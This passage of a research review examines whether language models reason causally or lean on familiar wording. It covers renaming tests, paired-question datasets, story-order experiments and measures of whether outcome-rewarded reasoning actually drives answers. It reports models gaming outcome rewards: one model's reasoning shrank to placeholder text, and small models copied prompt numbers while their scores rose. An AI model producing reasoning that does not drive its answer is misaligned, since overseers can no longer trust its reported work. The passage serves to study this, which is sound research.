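| CLadder, intervention | Large | 64.2% | 57.5% | 6.7 |
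| CRASS | Small | 74.8% | 47.8% | 27.0 |
| CRASS | Large | 91.6% | 62.0% | 29.6 |
| e-CARE | Small | 68.3% | 57.2% | 11.1 |
| e-CARE | Large | 81.1% | 63.0% | 18.1 |

The small-model averages for CRASS and e-CARE leave out the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, which gave the same answer to every question. Scores dropped in 39 of the 40 remaining combinations of model and test. The exception was Hermes 3, which gained 0.8 points on CLadder. Newer large models did no better than older ones, and DeepSeek-V3.2 fell from 60.6% to 50.8% on CLadder.

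Yu and Zhou found that the small models' accuracy fell most on questions about the average effect of a treatment, by 10.7 points. These questions are the most like causal claims a model may have memorised, such as "smoking causes cancer". Accuracy fell by 21.3 points in stories about vaccines, 16.7 in stories about obesity and 12.1 in stories about smoking, but rose by 8.8 in a story about water. As a control, the researchers also put placeholders into CLadder's nonsense stories, whose names are already invented words, and average accuracy barely changed.

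They conclude that current models, when they answer without examples, show little evidence of structural causal reasoning once familiar names are gone.

### Other explanations for the drops

Accuracy on association questions went from 50.8% to 51.2% with placeholders. Yu and Zhou take the lack of a drop as proof that placeholders don't simply make every question harder, but guessing would score about 50% on yes/no questions, so accuracy had almost no room to fall.

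The nonsense control has the same weakness. On the intervention questions, one model always answered "no", another answered "yes" 92% of the time, and the other three scored near chance, so placeholders could hardly have lowered the scores. The low scores are more informative than the lack of a gap, because invented words leave a question's grammar intact. The scores suggest that familiar names do help small models that have to answer immediately, although the commonsense and nonsense sets contain different questions.

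The drop was concentrated in average-effect questions partly also because accuracy on them had further to fall. It was 72.0% before renaming, higher than on any other type. But this can't fully explain the pattern, because accuracy on counterfactual questions with deterministic rules started at 60.6%, which also left room to fall, and dropped by only 2.8 points.

The evidence from the stories is weaker. Yu and Zhou rank the stories by the size of the drop and call the top five "high-prior", meaning models probably have strong expectations about them. The top five include stories about candles and penguins, and it isn't obvious that people or models have stronger causal expectations about penguins than about water. The evidence would have been more convincing if, before the test, people had rated how familiar each story was.

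Some of the drop may come from errors that the renaming introduced into the questions. The paper prints three questions that Qwen2.5 14B got right before renaming and wrong afterwards, chosen because the model's confidence fell the most on them. In one, about coffee and an alarm, the program replaced "drinking" but not "drink", so the renamed version gives figures for people who "drink coffee" and then asks whether "X2 coffee" makes the alarm more likely to ring. In another, freckles are X3 in the data, but the final sentence asks about X2, which stands for "treatment". Unless that is a misprint, the renamed version asks a different question from the original.

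Yu and Zhou acknowledge that some renamed questions are slightly ungrammatical, but they argue that the lack of a gap in the nonsense stories rules this out as the main cause. But scores on those stories lacked room to fall, and invented words probably have few verb forms for a program to mishandle. Mechanical replacement has caused similar errors in mathematics problems. *An Investigation of Robustness of LLMs in Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) describes a program that renamed the variable a to "coefalpha" and also changed the article "a", producing the phrase "coefalpha randomly chosen point".

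None of the three printed questions includes the causal graph either, although Yu and Zhou say the renamed questions contain it. The examples may be abridged, but if they are complete, some renamed questions have no definite answer, for the same reason that the hospital table gives none when "X3" replaces severity.

On CRASS and e-CARE, renaming removes facts needed to answer the questions. In the earlier example of the dropped glass, a man now drops X2 on X3, and the question is what would have happened if he had dropped it on X5. Answering requires knowing that X2 is fragile and X5 is soft, which the renaming hides. A perfect causal reasoner would also lose accuracy on such questions, so the losses of 27 to 30 points on CRASS don't measure reliance on wording cues. Asking people to answer the renamed questions would show how much of the loss is unavoidable.

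More surprisingly, the large models still scored 62% on CRASS with every noun gone and four options to choose from. The remaining verbs may be enough to answer some questions, or the options may contain cues, as they did in COPA. Testing models on the options alone would help distinguish these explanations.

Renaming changed more right answers to wrong ones in questions with more nouns. On e-CARE, the share of right answers that became wrong rose from 21% when the program replaced at most two nouns to 37% when it replaced eight or more. Yu and Zhou treat this as compatible with models losing memorised cues, but it is just as compatible with the questions losing facts. The consistency across models doesn't settle the matter, because they all saw the same altered text and damage to it would have lowered all their scores.

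A follow-up paper, *Vernier* (Yu, 2026), examined whether renamed questions lack the necessary information or models fail to use it. Yu trained models on pairs of CLadder questions, one original and one renamed, using the correct answer to both and a penalty for giving them different answer probabilities. In several Qwen and Llama models, the gap between original and renamed questions closed because accuracy on the renamed ones improved. After training, a simple classifier could also identify the original names more accurately from a model's internal representation of the renamed question. Yu concludes that the relevant content was already present and that the models had been misreading it.

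This counts against the idea that most of the renamed CLadder questions are unanswerable. But the classifier may have succeeded only because leftover words such as "coffee" reveal the story. The method failed on some other models, including Phi-3 and Gemma. In preliminary tests, Yu also found a similar pattern on two non-causal puzzle tasks, one about ordering and one about coloured objects. Part of the drop in *Caliper* may therefore come from a general difficulty with placeholders rather than from relying on causal knowledge.

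### When models reason before they answer

Nearly all of *Caliper*'s results are for models that answered immediately. Shrestha and colleagues let models work through CLadder questions before answering. They also checked their nonsense versions by hand, so broken sentences are less of a concern. The table compares accuracy on intervention questions for three models that appear in both studies and answered immediately in *Caliper*. The "lost" columns show how much of the accuracy above 50% disappeared when the familiar names were replaced.

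| Model | Immediate answer: original → renamed | Lost | With room for working: original → renamed | Lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 65.0% → 54.8% | 68% | 87.3% → 86.3% | 3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 59.8% → 53.6% | 63% | 79.7% → 68.0% | 39% |
| Mistral 7B | 58.4% → 51.2% | 86% | 63.5% → 61.9% | 12% |

DeepSeek-V3 lost about two thirds of its above-chance accuracy when it had to answer immediately, but almost none when it could reason first. Llama lost more points when it could reason first than when it answered immediately, because it had more accuracy to lose, but it lost a smaller share. The comparison is rough because the papers used different samples and replacements. Still, DeepSeek-V3's 86.3% on questions about invented words is hard to reconcile with the claim that such models only recall familiar relations.

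The next table gives Shrestha and colleagues' results at all three levels for the two reasoning models they tested, with GPT-4o and the average of all 13 models for comparison.

| Model | Association | Intervention | Counterfactual | All levels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3-mini | 96.8% → 92.6% | 88.3% → 89.8% | 74.6% → 80.2% | 86.3% → 87.1% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 97.3% → 94.3% | 86.8% → 88.8% | 81.9% → 78.4% | 89.1% → 86.9% |
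| GPT-4o | 95.1% → 89.9% | 90.9% → 88.3% | 70.1% → 64.1% | 84.3% → 79.3% |
| Average of 13 | 84.4% → 80.3% | 83.8% → 81.8% | 66.8% → 64.1% | 77.3% → 74.2% |

Overall, o3-mini did slightly better with nonsense words and DeepSeek-R1 slightly worse. Judging by the scores, there were only about 200 intervention questions, so a two-point rise on them is about four more correct answers and could easily be luck.

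These results also provide the control that *Caliper* lacked, because accuracy on association questions was high enough for a drop to show. It fell by 4.1 points on average, twice as much as on intervention questions. Yu and Zhou's finding that renaming mainly affects intervention questions therefore seems to come from their immediate-answer format, in which models were guessing on association questions.

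Yu and Zhou tested one reasoning model, DeepSeek-R1. Its accuracy fell by 3.2 points on CLadder, 15.7 on CRASS and 15.1 on e-CARE. Each drop was smaller than the average for the large models on the same test. About 20% of its responses had no readable answer, which makes the small CLadder drop hard to interpret. The larger drops on CRASS and e-CARE are unsurprising, since reasoning cannot recover the missing facts about X2 and X5.

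The researchers also tried to get the small models to reason by giving them a four-step prompt for causal questions. About half the responses contained no readable yes or no and counted as wrong. They had limited each response to 256 tokens (words or parts of words), which may have been too few to finish all four steps, so this isn't good evidence that reasoning doesn't help.

Showing the models five solved examples raised Qwen2.5 14B's accuracy on renamed questions to 72.2%, even though it still had to answer immediately and the examples used familiar names. The published averages imply that it did about three points better on the renamed questions than on the originals. The other four models still had an average gap of 2.6 points, and three of them became less accurate on the originals. So at least one model could handle placeholders once it had seen what sort of answer the questions required.

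Fewer renaming tests cover 2026 models, and most of those involve other tasks. *CausalDS*, in which models analyse data by writing code, presented one formal problem as four stories with different variable names. Both models tested gave mostly the same set of answers each time. But all four versions used meaningful names, so the result shows only that the choice of story mattered little. It doesn't show whether the models could do without familiar words.

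*CTE-Bench* (2026) asks models to predict what a piece of software would have done if one of its steps had been different. Replacing names in the code with neutral labels lowered the main score by 2.7 points. Answers from an original run and a renamed run matched as often as answers from two renamed runs, so renaming changed individual answers little beyond the usual variation between runs.

Familiar names can even lower accuracy. *Benchmarking large language models for parameter-level structural identifiability classification* (2026) tests whether models can tell if data could in principle determine the parameters of an epidemic model, which is a mathematical question rather than a causal one. When generic symbols replaced the usual names, GPT-5.5's accuracy rose from 90.6% to 93.6% at its highest reasoning setting and from 86.4% to 91.0% in its instant version. Accuracy changed little for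 two Claude models, rising for one and falling for the other.

### The missing experiment

No one seems to have published a renaming test of CLadder or Corr2Cause with reasoning models from 2026. Such a test could also avoid the problems in the earlier tests.

The researchers would generate three versions of each question from the same causal model, one with familiar names, one with invented words and one with symbols such as X1. Generating each version afresh, instead of replacing words in a finished question, would prevent mismatches such as "drink" and "X2". Every version would state the full causal graph, so that no fact depended on a name. Each language model would answer once immediately and once after reasoning, with enough space to finish. Repeating every condition would show how much its answers vary even when nothing changes.

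The questions would also have to be hard enough to leave room for improvement, but not so hard that models guess. Asking for numerical answers would help, because a score of 60% would then be far above chance. Some questions should have different answers depending on whether a variable is observed or set, so that a model using the comparer's method would fail on them whatever names are used.

If the performance gap between familiar names and their replacements disappeared only when models reasoned before answering, the models would be using familiar names as a shortcut for quick answers, and reasoning would make that shortcut unnecessary. If the gap remained for symbols but not for invented words, the models would be having trouble with placeholders. If it remained for both, in questions that state every fact, that would be good evidence that the models still rely on what they know about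 the named things.

The same test would be most useful for studying rewards if researchers ran it before and after training. Chen and colleagues came close to this when they found that training only on meaningful names made their model much worse at rephrased questions, but they changed the wording of those questions as well as the training names. In a cleaner version, researchers would train two copies of a model with the same outcome reward and causal problems, one with familiar names and the other with names that change every time. If the first copy's gap between scores on familiar and replaced names grew as its benchmark score rose, the reward would be strengthening its reliance on names.

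## Tests where familiar wording points to the wrong answer

A renaming test removes the familiar words, so a model that relied on them has to guess. Other tests keep the words but change the causal relation, so that such a model answers wrongly. For instance, the recaller in the hospital example gets every question about a harmful treatment wrong. A score far below chance is easier to interpret than one near 50%, because guessing can't explain it.

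A model may follow a cue only some of the time. Suppose it infers the answers to a share $k$ of yes/no questions, follows the cue on a share $c$, and guesses on the remaining share $g$. Its accuracy will be different on questions where the cue agrees with the correct answer and questions where it conflicts:

$$a_{\text{agree}} = k + c + \tfrac{g}{2}, \qquad a_{\text{conflict}} = k + \tfrac{g}{2}$$

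The difference between a model's accuracy when the cue agrees with the right answer and its accuracy when the cue conflicts is $c$, the share of questions on which the model follows the cue. A model that scores 90% when the cue agrees and 60% when it conflicts is following the cue on 30% of the questions. When the drinks were called HealthPlus and UltraSugar, GPT-4o scored 100% and 0%, so by this measure it relied entirely on the names.

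The calculation assumes that the conflicting questions are no harder than the others apart from the misleading cue, and most objections to these tests are about that assumption. A test also needs questions where the cue points to the right answer, or a model could do well by always going against the cue.

### CausalFlip: paired questions with opposite answers

*CausalFlip* (Wang, Zhu and Li, 2026) uses the training data to create a misleading cue. It contains pairs of similar questions about the same three events, one with the answer yes and the other with the answer no. One question from each pair goes into the training set and the other into the test set. A model that copies the answer from the most similar training question will therefore get the test question wrong.

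The dataset has separate parts for confounders, chains and colliders. These are two pairs from the confounder part, slightly reworded:

| Structure | Does the first event cause the second? | Does the third event cause both? |
|---|---|---|
| Base | Do more umbrella sales cause traffic jams during the monsoon season? No | Does the monsoon season cause more umbrella sales and traffic jams? Yes |
| Opposite | Does more typing practice cause typing speed during city budget week? Yes | Does city budget week cause more typing practice and typing speed? No |

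The "Opposite" pairs prevent a model from answering from the form of the question alone. If all the pairs had the "Base" structure, the answer to the first question would always be no.

In the chain part, the questions are whether X directly causes Z and whether X increases Y, which increases Z. The answers are no and yes in Base pairs, while in Opposite pairs X affects Z directly and Y plays no role. In the collider part, the questions are whether X causes Y and whether X and Y both cause Z. Half of the pairs in each part are questions and half are statements that the model must accept or reject, which makes four categories of equal size across the two structures.

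Wang and colleagues tested Llama 3.2 3B before training and after three kinds of supervised fine-tuning. The first used only questions and answers. The second added a line of reasoning before each answer. For a Base confounder pair, the reasoning is that no directed path leads from X to Y and that adjusting for Z closes the back door between them. The third, which they call implicit causal reasoning, uses the same lines but gradually stops training the model to reproduce them, beginning with the first words. The aim is for the model to do that part of the reasoning internally.

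In another experiment, the researchers added the same irrelevant passage before every line of reasoning. Each part of the dataset has 1,000 test questions.

| Training | Confounder | Chain | Collider |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 52.9% | 61.2% | 62.9% |
| Answers only | 52.4% | 63.9% | 65.5% |
| Reasoning and answers | 89.2% | 69.0% | 85.6% |
| Implicit | 90.0% | 75.7% | 84.9% |
| Reasoning and answers, irrelevant passage | 69.9% | 54.7% | 71.0% |
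| Implicit, irrelevant passage | 76.9% | 69.2% | 76.8% |

Answer-only training seems to have taught Wang and colleagues' model very little, either about causal structure or about matching similar wording. The trained model scored 52% to 66%, within three points of the untrained model in each part, a difference that could be luck. Wang and colleagues conclude that answer-only training fails because it relies on similar wording instead of causal structure, but a model that consistently copied the answer to the paired training question would score close to 0%.

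The effects of copying and real learning may have cancelled out. To find out, the researchers could train a second model on the same number of questions but keep both questions of each pair on the same side of the split. If copying is the problem, the second model should do better on its test questions.

### What the reasoning lines taught

Training with reasoning lines raised accuracy on confounder questions by more than 36 points. But the test questions don't state the causal graph. To answer the umbrella question, a model has to know that rain increases umbrella sales and slows traffic. The recaller could do well here if it had learned about the right events. CausalFlip therefore tests whether a model can connect what it knows about events to the right question, and a wrong answer may only mean that the model didn't know the facts.

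The split may also reveal some of the facts being tested, because every test question shares its three events with a training question. If the model learned from the first umbrella question that the monsoon season creates a back door between umbrella sales and traffic jams, it already has most of the answer to the second. Answer-only training contains this information too, but a model would have to infer it from the answer and the form of the question. Testing on events that never appeared in training would show how much the overlap matters.

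A model may be able to tell the structures apart more easily by checking whether all three events belong together. In all three parts of the dataset, the Opposite structure leaves one event out of the causal relation. City budget week, for example, has no obvious connection with typing, whereas the monsoon season is related to both of the other events in its question. If the left-out events are usually as irrelevant as city budget week, a model could identify the structure from association alone, without any knowledge of which event causes which. The researchers balanced how often events appear in each category and replaced some that were too common, but that wouldn't remove this cue.

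The reasoning lines are templates, so a model can learn to choose the right stock sentence for a question and then give the answer that always follows it. Training on them may help bring out causal knowledge, but the researchers score only the final yes or no, so the accuracy doesn't show whether the sentence was correct. They also don't report how the untrained model would do if it had to reason before answering. Some of the gain may come simply from writing something first, as it seems to in CLadder.

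The irrelevant passage lowered accuracy by an average of 16.1 points after ordinary training with reasoning and 9.2 points after implicit training. Wang and colleagues take the smaller drop as evidence that implicit training makes a model less dependent on wording. But they describe putting the passage in the training examples, just before the reasoning. Implicit training gradually stops correcting the model's words, starting with the earliest, which include the passage. One model was therefore corrected on the passage throughout training, while the other was corrected on it less and less. The comparison would be fairer if both models were trained on examples without the passage and it appeared only in the test.

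All of these results come from a single 3-billion-parameter model, and none of the training used rewards, so they don't show how larger models would do or whether an outcome reward would encourage copying. The pairing is still a good idea because it penalizes one shortcut. The test would be stronger if each question stated its causal graph and used events that are all plausibly related.

### Stories told out of causal order

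A story can describe the causal graph in ordinary language. Khurram Yamin, Shantanu Gupta, Gaurav Ghosal, Zachary Lipton and Bryan Wilder of Carnegie Mellon University wrote stories in which each event explicitly leads to the next, then asked models whether one event caused another. Their paper, *LLMs Struggle to Balance Reasoning and World Knowledge in Causal Narrative Understanding*, appeared at the machine learning conference ICLR in 2026. *Failure Modes of LLMs for Causal Reasoning on Narratives* (2024) is apparently an earlier version.

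The researchers had a language model invent events, linked 4 to 20 of them into a causal chain, and had the model write one sentence for each link. "Forward" stories describe causes before effects, while "reverse" stories start with the last link in the chain. One reverse story begins with a charity fundraiser made possible by a successful wine tasting, then explains that the wine tasting resulted from an art exhibition. Reverse stories state the causal facts as clearly as forward ones, but a model that treats whatever comes first as the cause will get the direction wrong.

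GPT-4o did very well on forward stories but much worse on reverse ones, especially when they were long. Asking it to reason step by step or showing it solved examples made little difference. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and two Llama models had the same weakness. Joshi and colleagues had found a similar pattern in Llama 2 after training it on facts in a fixed order, but here the whole story was in the prompt.

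The models could often recover the order of events when given a different task. Yamin and colleagues had GPT-4o list all the events as a causal graph, then used a program to read the yes/no answers off the graph. This worked about as well for reverse stories as for forward ones, and roughly 50% better on reverse stories than the other methods. The advantage disappeared when they gave GPT-4o both the graph and the story and had it answer the questions itself. GPT-4o could extract the right relations from reverse stories but often didn't use them to answer a question about two events, so its errors don't show that it couldn't understand those stories.

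GPT-5 in its high reasoning setting had no such gap between forward and reverse stories, which suggests that it wasn't relying on the order in which events were told. The researchers also treat its occasional mistakes on forward stories as a sign of actual reasoning, since a model relying on order would get them all right. That is much weaker evidence, because models make mistakes for many reasons.

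### Stories that contradict what a model knows

In another experiment, the stories presented events in causal order but contained unlikely causal links. In one story, a stressful job causes lack of sleep, which causes happiness, which improves the character's thinking. A model that relies on general knowledge will deny that the job led to happiness, even though it did in the story. GPT-4o and Claude did poorly on such stories, worse than the Llama models. GPT-5 did considerably better. Model size therefore doesn't seem to protect against this error.

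The researchers repeated the test with chains of three to nine events from CauseNet, a large collection of causal claims from Wikipedia and other web pages. They first asked each model whether a causal effect between two events would be typical. This identifies the model's expectations before the test, which *Caliper*'s ranking of stories does not do. About 5% of the relations conflicted with what the model believed, including an indirect effect of streambank erosion on higher prices.

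The table compares accuracy on event pairs that fit the model's expectations with accuracy on pairs that conflict with them. A language model wrote the "generated" stories, and the "web" stories consist of sentences from CauseNet's sources.

| Model and stories | Direct answer: fits → conflicts | Step by step: fits → conflicts | From extracted graph: fits → conflicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, generated | 99.8% → 67.2% | 99.6% → 73.1% | 99.9% → 98.7% |
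| GPT-4o, web | 90.9% → 52.1% | 89.2% → 57.6% | 97.9% → 93.2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, generated | 88.4% → 61.4% | 83.7% → 57.9% | 99.5% → 98.2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, web | 81.6% → 48.8% | 79.2% → 49.9% | 95.1% → 93.2% |

If the conflicting pairs were otherwise equally hard, GPT-4o would be answering from its expectations on about a third of the questions about generated stories. With step-by-step reasoning, that share would fall to about a quarter.

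But some of the "wrong" answers may be defensible, particularly for the web stories. One chain runs from higher prices to reduced demand to lower prices. In the web version, the first sentence is a general statement about prices and demand, and the second is about lower prices and exports of soybeans and corn. The answer key implies that higher prices caused lower prices, but a careful reader could say that the sentences describe different situations. Also, even when each link in a chain is true, the first event may not cause the last. Such problems are probably more common among conflicting pairs, since events at opposite ends of a chain are less likely to be obviously connected.

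To check the stories, the researchers had three graduate students reconstruct the causal chains from 150 stories of each kind, with two students reading each story. Both students got the whole chain right for 97% to 98% of the stories. The students were given the list of events and asked to arrange them in a chain, so their results show that the stories convey the intended order, but not that people would answer the yes/no questions as the key does.

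The models had similar help when they extracted graphs from the CauseNet stories. The prompt told them to put every event into a single chain, so they couldn't deny a link that seemed implausible. Every story in this experiment was also in causal order, so a model could produce a perfect chain by listing the events as they appeared. The scores of 93% to 99% therefore overstate how well graph extraction overcomes false expectations. Listing the events as they appeared can't explain GPT-4o's success on reverse stories, where it would give the wrong chain. A fairer comparison would also tell the model in the yes/no version that all the events form one chain.

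Some of the reverse stories from CauseNet are also hard to read. One generated story about bankruptcy and anger repeats a long clause about the sting of rejection in all three sentences. Clumsy writing may partly explain lower accuracy on such stories.

The shape of the causal graph mattered less than order or expectations. Accuracy was somewhat lower on stories with forks and colliders than on simple chains, and extracting a graph from the CauseNet versions didn't help much. Longer chains lowered accuracy mainly when a misleading cue was present. This suggests that the models had more trouble rejecting a tempting answer than keeping track of many events.

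### Familiar tasks under changed rules

*Reasoning or Reciting?* (Wu, Qiu and colleagues, 2023), an influential earlier study, used the same approach on mostly non-causal tasks. It tested models on 11 kinds of familiar task under both the usual rules and changed ones. One was base-9 addition, which Vashishtha and colleagues cite as needing no abduction.

The researchers also used simpler questions to check that the models understood each new rule. For base 9, they asked which number comes after a given one. The table shows some of GPT-4's results when it reasoned step by step.

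| Task | Changed rule | Usual rule | Changed rule | Check of the new rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-digit addition | Base 9 | 98.2% | 38.6% | 90.0% |
| Running Python programs | Positions in a list start at 1, not 0 | 73.5% | 24.8% | 90.9% |
| Judging logical arguments | Premises contradict common sense | 98.8% | 82.7% | 97.4% |
| Judging whether chess openings are legal | Knights and bishops swap places | 87.8% | 53.6% | 100% |
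| Finding the third card in the game SET | Numbers must be two alike and one different | 100% | 61.0% | 96.0% |

The chess openings were evenly split between legal and illegal, so 53.6% is hardly better than guessing. On most other tasks, GPT-4 kept part of its ability. Wu and colleagues conclude that models have some general skill but also rely on procedures that work only under the usual conditions. They don't treat reasoning and reciting as mutually exclusive, partly because models and tasks that scored higher under the usual rules also tended to score higher under the changed ones.

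Their logic task is the most similar to the causal tests. Even on problems with unchanged premises, all four models they tested did better when the premises were true in the real world, and when the truth of the conclusion matched the correct answer. A model that judged only whether the conclusion followed from the premises would show neither pattern.

The main objection is that an unfamiliar rule may be harder. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that base 11 has an extra digit and that sums in base 9 are longer on average. They also discuss asking a model to name a note in a well-known melody after a change of key. A musician might do this by recalling the note in the original key and then shifting it. A lower score would then reflect the extra step as well as reliance on the familiar version.

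The results for different bases partly answer this objection. GPT-4 scored 98.2% in base 10, 60.2% in base 8 and 38.6% in base 9, although base 9 lies between the other two and should be intermediate in difficulty. It probably did better in base 8 than in base 9 because base 8 is more common in computing, and therefore in training text. With one solved example, accuracy rose to 97.3% in base 8 but only 48.1% in base 9. With 16 examples, it reached 99.9% in base 8 and 88.4% in base 9.

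This is good evidence that familiarity matters, though not that GPT-4 had memorised the sums. People also calculate more reliably in a number system they have practised. Wu and colleagues suspect that people could overcome the difference with enough time, but they didn't test this on people. GPT-4 improved rapidly when given examples, which fits an unpractised skill better than a complete inability to add in other bases.

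They also see evidence of memorisation in longer sums, where accuracy fell much more slowly in base 10 than in other bases. But a small error rate on short sums leads to a slow decline whether or not the model has memorised anything. If a four-digit sum is like two separate two-digit sums, the chance of getting it right is the two-digit accuracy squared. This gives 14.9% for base 9, where GPT-4 scored 14.6%, and 96.4% for base 10, where it scored lower, at 83.4%.

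These GPT-4 results are from 2023 and are weak evidence about current models. *Recitation over Reasoning* (2025) reported that the problem persisted in stronger models, including OpenAI's o1. It tests models on 158 pairs of text problems and 57 pairs of image problems in Chinese, mostly at elementary-school level. The problems in each pair differ in a small but crucial condition. Accuracy often fell by more than 60% on the altered version because models gave the solution to the usual problem. However, a subtle change may look like a misprint, and people could miss it too. The pairs therefore test both whether a model notices the new condition and whether it can reason from it.

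Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking RL Evaluation*, extended the approach to models trained with rewards. They first compared training on a benchmark's training questions with training on its test questions. On the MATH benchmark, a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model scored 68.8% before training. GRPO raised this to 74.0% with either set of questions. SFT on worked solutions lowered it to 42.0% with the training questions and to 64.2% with the test questions.

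Chen and colleagues take the equal GRPO scores to mean that unseen questions from the same benchmark no longer test generalisation well. The scores could also mean that GRPO doesn't make models memorise many individual answers. Under either explanation, models could still be relying on a cue that works equally well in both sets of questions. A label-flipped pair or a changed rule can reveal such a cue. When the researchers changed the conditions of problems, models with high benchmark scores did markedly worse. Neither this result nor the similar experiment in *The Paradox of Outcome Optimization* is enough on its own to show that the rewards caused the weakness.

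## Rewards that check the reasoning steps or compare answers across questions

A correct answer doesn't show how the model reached it, so several groups have also tried to reward the written reasoning. This helps only if the model uses that reasoning to reach its answer. In the hospital example, the recaller could choose "yes" immediately and then write a convincing paragraph about adjusting for severity. A grader that approved the paragraph would reward an inference the model never made.

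### Cutting the reasoning short

Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, developed two measures to test the link. For the first, they cut off a response's reasoning after $k$ tokens and make the model answer at once. Let $p_k$ be the probability that it then gives to the answer it eventually chose, and $p_T$ the probability after all $T$ tokens. The Causal Importance of Reasoning (CIR) is

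$$\text{CIR}=\frac{1}{T}\sum_{k=1}^{T}\text{JS}(p_k,\,p_T)$$

where JS, the Jensen–Shannon divergence, is 0 when the two probabilities are equal and grows as they move apart. If the recaller gives "yes" a probability of 0.99 from start to finish, its CIR is 0. Suppose the adjuster is at 0.5 until it completes the calculation halfway through the text, and at 1 from then on. With logarithms to base 2, the divergence is 0.31 in the first half and 0 in the second, so the CIR is about 0.16.

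On a yes/no question, a model that gives each answer a probability of 0.5 until the last word can't get a CIR above 0.31, however much it depends on its reasoning. When the answer is one of many possible numbers, $p_k$ can start near 0 and the CIR can approach 1, so scores on the two kinds of question aren't comparable. Yu and colleagues prioritized tasks with more than two possible answers, whereas many causal benchmarks ask for a yes or no.

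Their other measure, Sufficiency of Reasoning (SR), tests whether someone else could get the answer from the reasoning. They delete the answer from the text and give the rest to a verifier, GPT-4o-mini, once with the question and once without. SR is 1 if the verifier gives the same answer both times and 0 otherwise. They acknowledge that this is lenient, because reasoning with missing steps can still pass.

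They then trained models with GRPO, separately on each of 40 kinds of program-generated puzzle, such as rotating a matrix or counting letters. The reward depended only on the answer. In the 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model, CIR fell on 19 of the 40 tasks and SR on 17. By the end, CIR was below 0.1 on 18 tasks, so cutting the reasoning short hardly changed the answer. In an extreme case, a Llama model's entire reasoning on a number puzzle had become "reasoning process here", the placeholder text from its instructions.

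To check whether the reasoning really made no difference, the researchers also trained the same model to answer directly. On tasks where both measures had ended below 0.15, direct answering scored about 5 points higher on average. On the other tasks, training with reasoning scored 18 points higher. This control makes the low scores much more convincing because it doesn't depend on interrupting the model's reasoning.

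None of the 40 tasks is about cause and effect, but Lu and colleagues saw something similar in the smallest models they trained on causal questions. These models stopped working through the sums and copied numbers from the prompt instead, and their scores rose.

The link between reasoning and answers did strengthen on some tasks, mostly those where accuracy rose by more than 50 points. It also strengthened on the hardest level of MATH, a collection of competition problems, where CIR rose from 0.23 to 0.51, SR from 0.23 to 0.42 and accuracy from 11% to 56%. An outcome reward seems to preserve useful reasoning when the model can't get the answer without it. This is a reason to prefer causal questions with numerical answers that take several steps to work out.

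### Replacing the reasoning with nonsense

Fu, Bao and colleagues (2025), in *Correlation or Causation*, reached the more favourable conclusion that RLVR brings models closer to an ideal in which the reasoning determines the answer. They tested this by separately replacing the model's reasoning with random reasoning and adding a false hint to the question, such as "I think the answer is w", where w is wrong. They measured each effect as a share of the accuracy the model could lose. For example, random reasoning lowered DeepSeek-R1's accuracy on three-digit multiplication from 99.0% to 65.2%, an effect of 34.1%.

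A model counts as ideal on a task if random reasoning has a statistically significant effect and the hint doesn't. QwQ-32B, trained mainly with RLVR, was ideal on five of six tasks, as was DeepSeek-R1. Three models that had learned by imitating DeepSeek-R1's reasoning were each ideal on three. These models differ in many ways, so the better evidence is Fu and colleagues' comparison of Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct before and after GRPO training on mathematics.

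| Task | Effect of random reasoning | Effect of false hint | Ideal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Addition | 69.3% → 93.8% | 7.2% → 20.4% | no → no |
| Multiplication | 72.3% → 72.4% | 6.3% → 9.0% | no → no |
| MATH500 | 90.2% → 72.9% | 13.1% → 0% | no → yes |
| ProofWriter (logic) | 49.9% → 39.2% | 11.2% → 1.5% | no → yes |
| FOLIO (logic) | 58.1% → 46.0% | 3.8% → 0% | yes → yes |
| LogiQA (logic) | 27.3% → 27.7% | 3.1% → 1.9% | no → yes |
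| Average | 61.2% → 58.7% | 7.5% → 5.5% | 1 → 4 tasks |

The number of ideal tasks rose from one to four, but the average effect of the reasoning fell slightly. All three new ideal tasks qualified because the hint no longer had a significant effect. Some classifications also depend on the number of questions in the test. Before training, the model counted as ideal on FOLIO, where a hint effect of 3.8% on 204 questions wasn't significant, but not on LogiQA, where a smaller effect of 3.1% on 600 questions was.

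RLVR strengthened the role of reasoning when training started from the base version of the same model, which had not learned to follow instructions. The effect of random reasoning rose from 27% to 89% on arithmetic, but only from 38% to 41% on logic.

In another experiment, which bears more directly on surface patterns, they added irrelevant numbers to the MATH500 problems, such as values for two letters that don't occur in the formula. This reduced the instruction-tuned model's accuracy by 39% before GRPO training, but by only about 17% after 2,000 steps. So an outcome reward can make a model less easily distracted, at least in the subject it was trained on.

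### Why the two papers disagree

The tasks partly explain the disagreement. Yu and colleagues trained on one kind of puzzle at a time, which gives a model thousands of chances to find a trick for that puzzle. Fu and colleagues trained on varied maths problems and then tested on other subjects as well. The choice of model doesn't explain the disagreement, since both papers report GRPO results for the instruction-tuned 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5.

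The papers also use different measures. Even on competition maths, CIR more than doubled in one paper while the effect of random reasoning fell from 90% to 73% in the other. Both results could be correct, because a model may need its own reasoning to find an answer and still be able to disregard nonsense put in its place. Cutting off its reasoning would then change its answer a great deal, and random reasoning would change it less. A large effect of random reasoning isn't wholly desirable anyway, since it means the model follows whatever text comes before the answer, even if it is nonsense.

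Neither measure tests whether the reasoning is valid. In the hospital example, the comparer uses the wrong method when it subtracts 0.68 from 0.50 and reports an effect of −0.18. Its reasoning would still score high on both importance and sufficiency, because its answer depends entirely on the subtraction and anyone could reproduce it.

### Paying for reasoning that matters

Yu and colleagues tried two remedies. Before RLVR, they trained the model to imitate reasoning written by OpenAI's o3-mini, without the final answers, for eight of the tasks on which both measures had ended near zero. The figures below are approximate values at the end of RLVR.

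| Examples imitated | CIR | SR | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.05 | under 0.1 | 0.3 |
| 2 or 8 | 0.18–0.28 | 0.45–0.5 | 0.5 or more |
| 64 | 0.4 | 0.65 | 0.5 or more |
| 512 | 0.4 | 0.75 | up to 0.63 |

A handful of examples was enough to keep the reasoning from dwindling, which is an easy fix if good examples exist. The examples also show how to solve the puzzles, so the gain in accuracy may come as much from learning a method as from writing in a more useful style.

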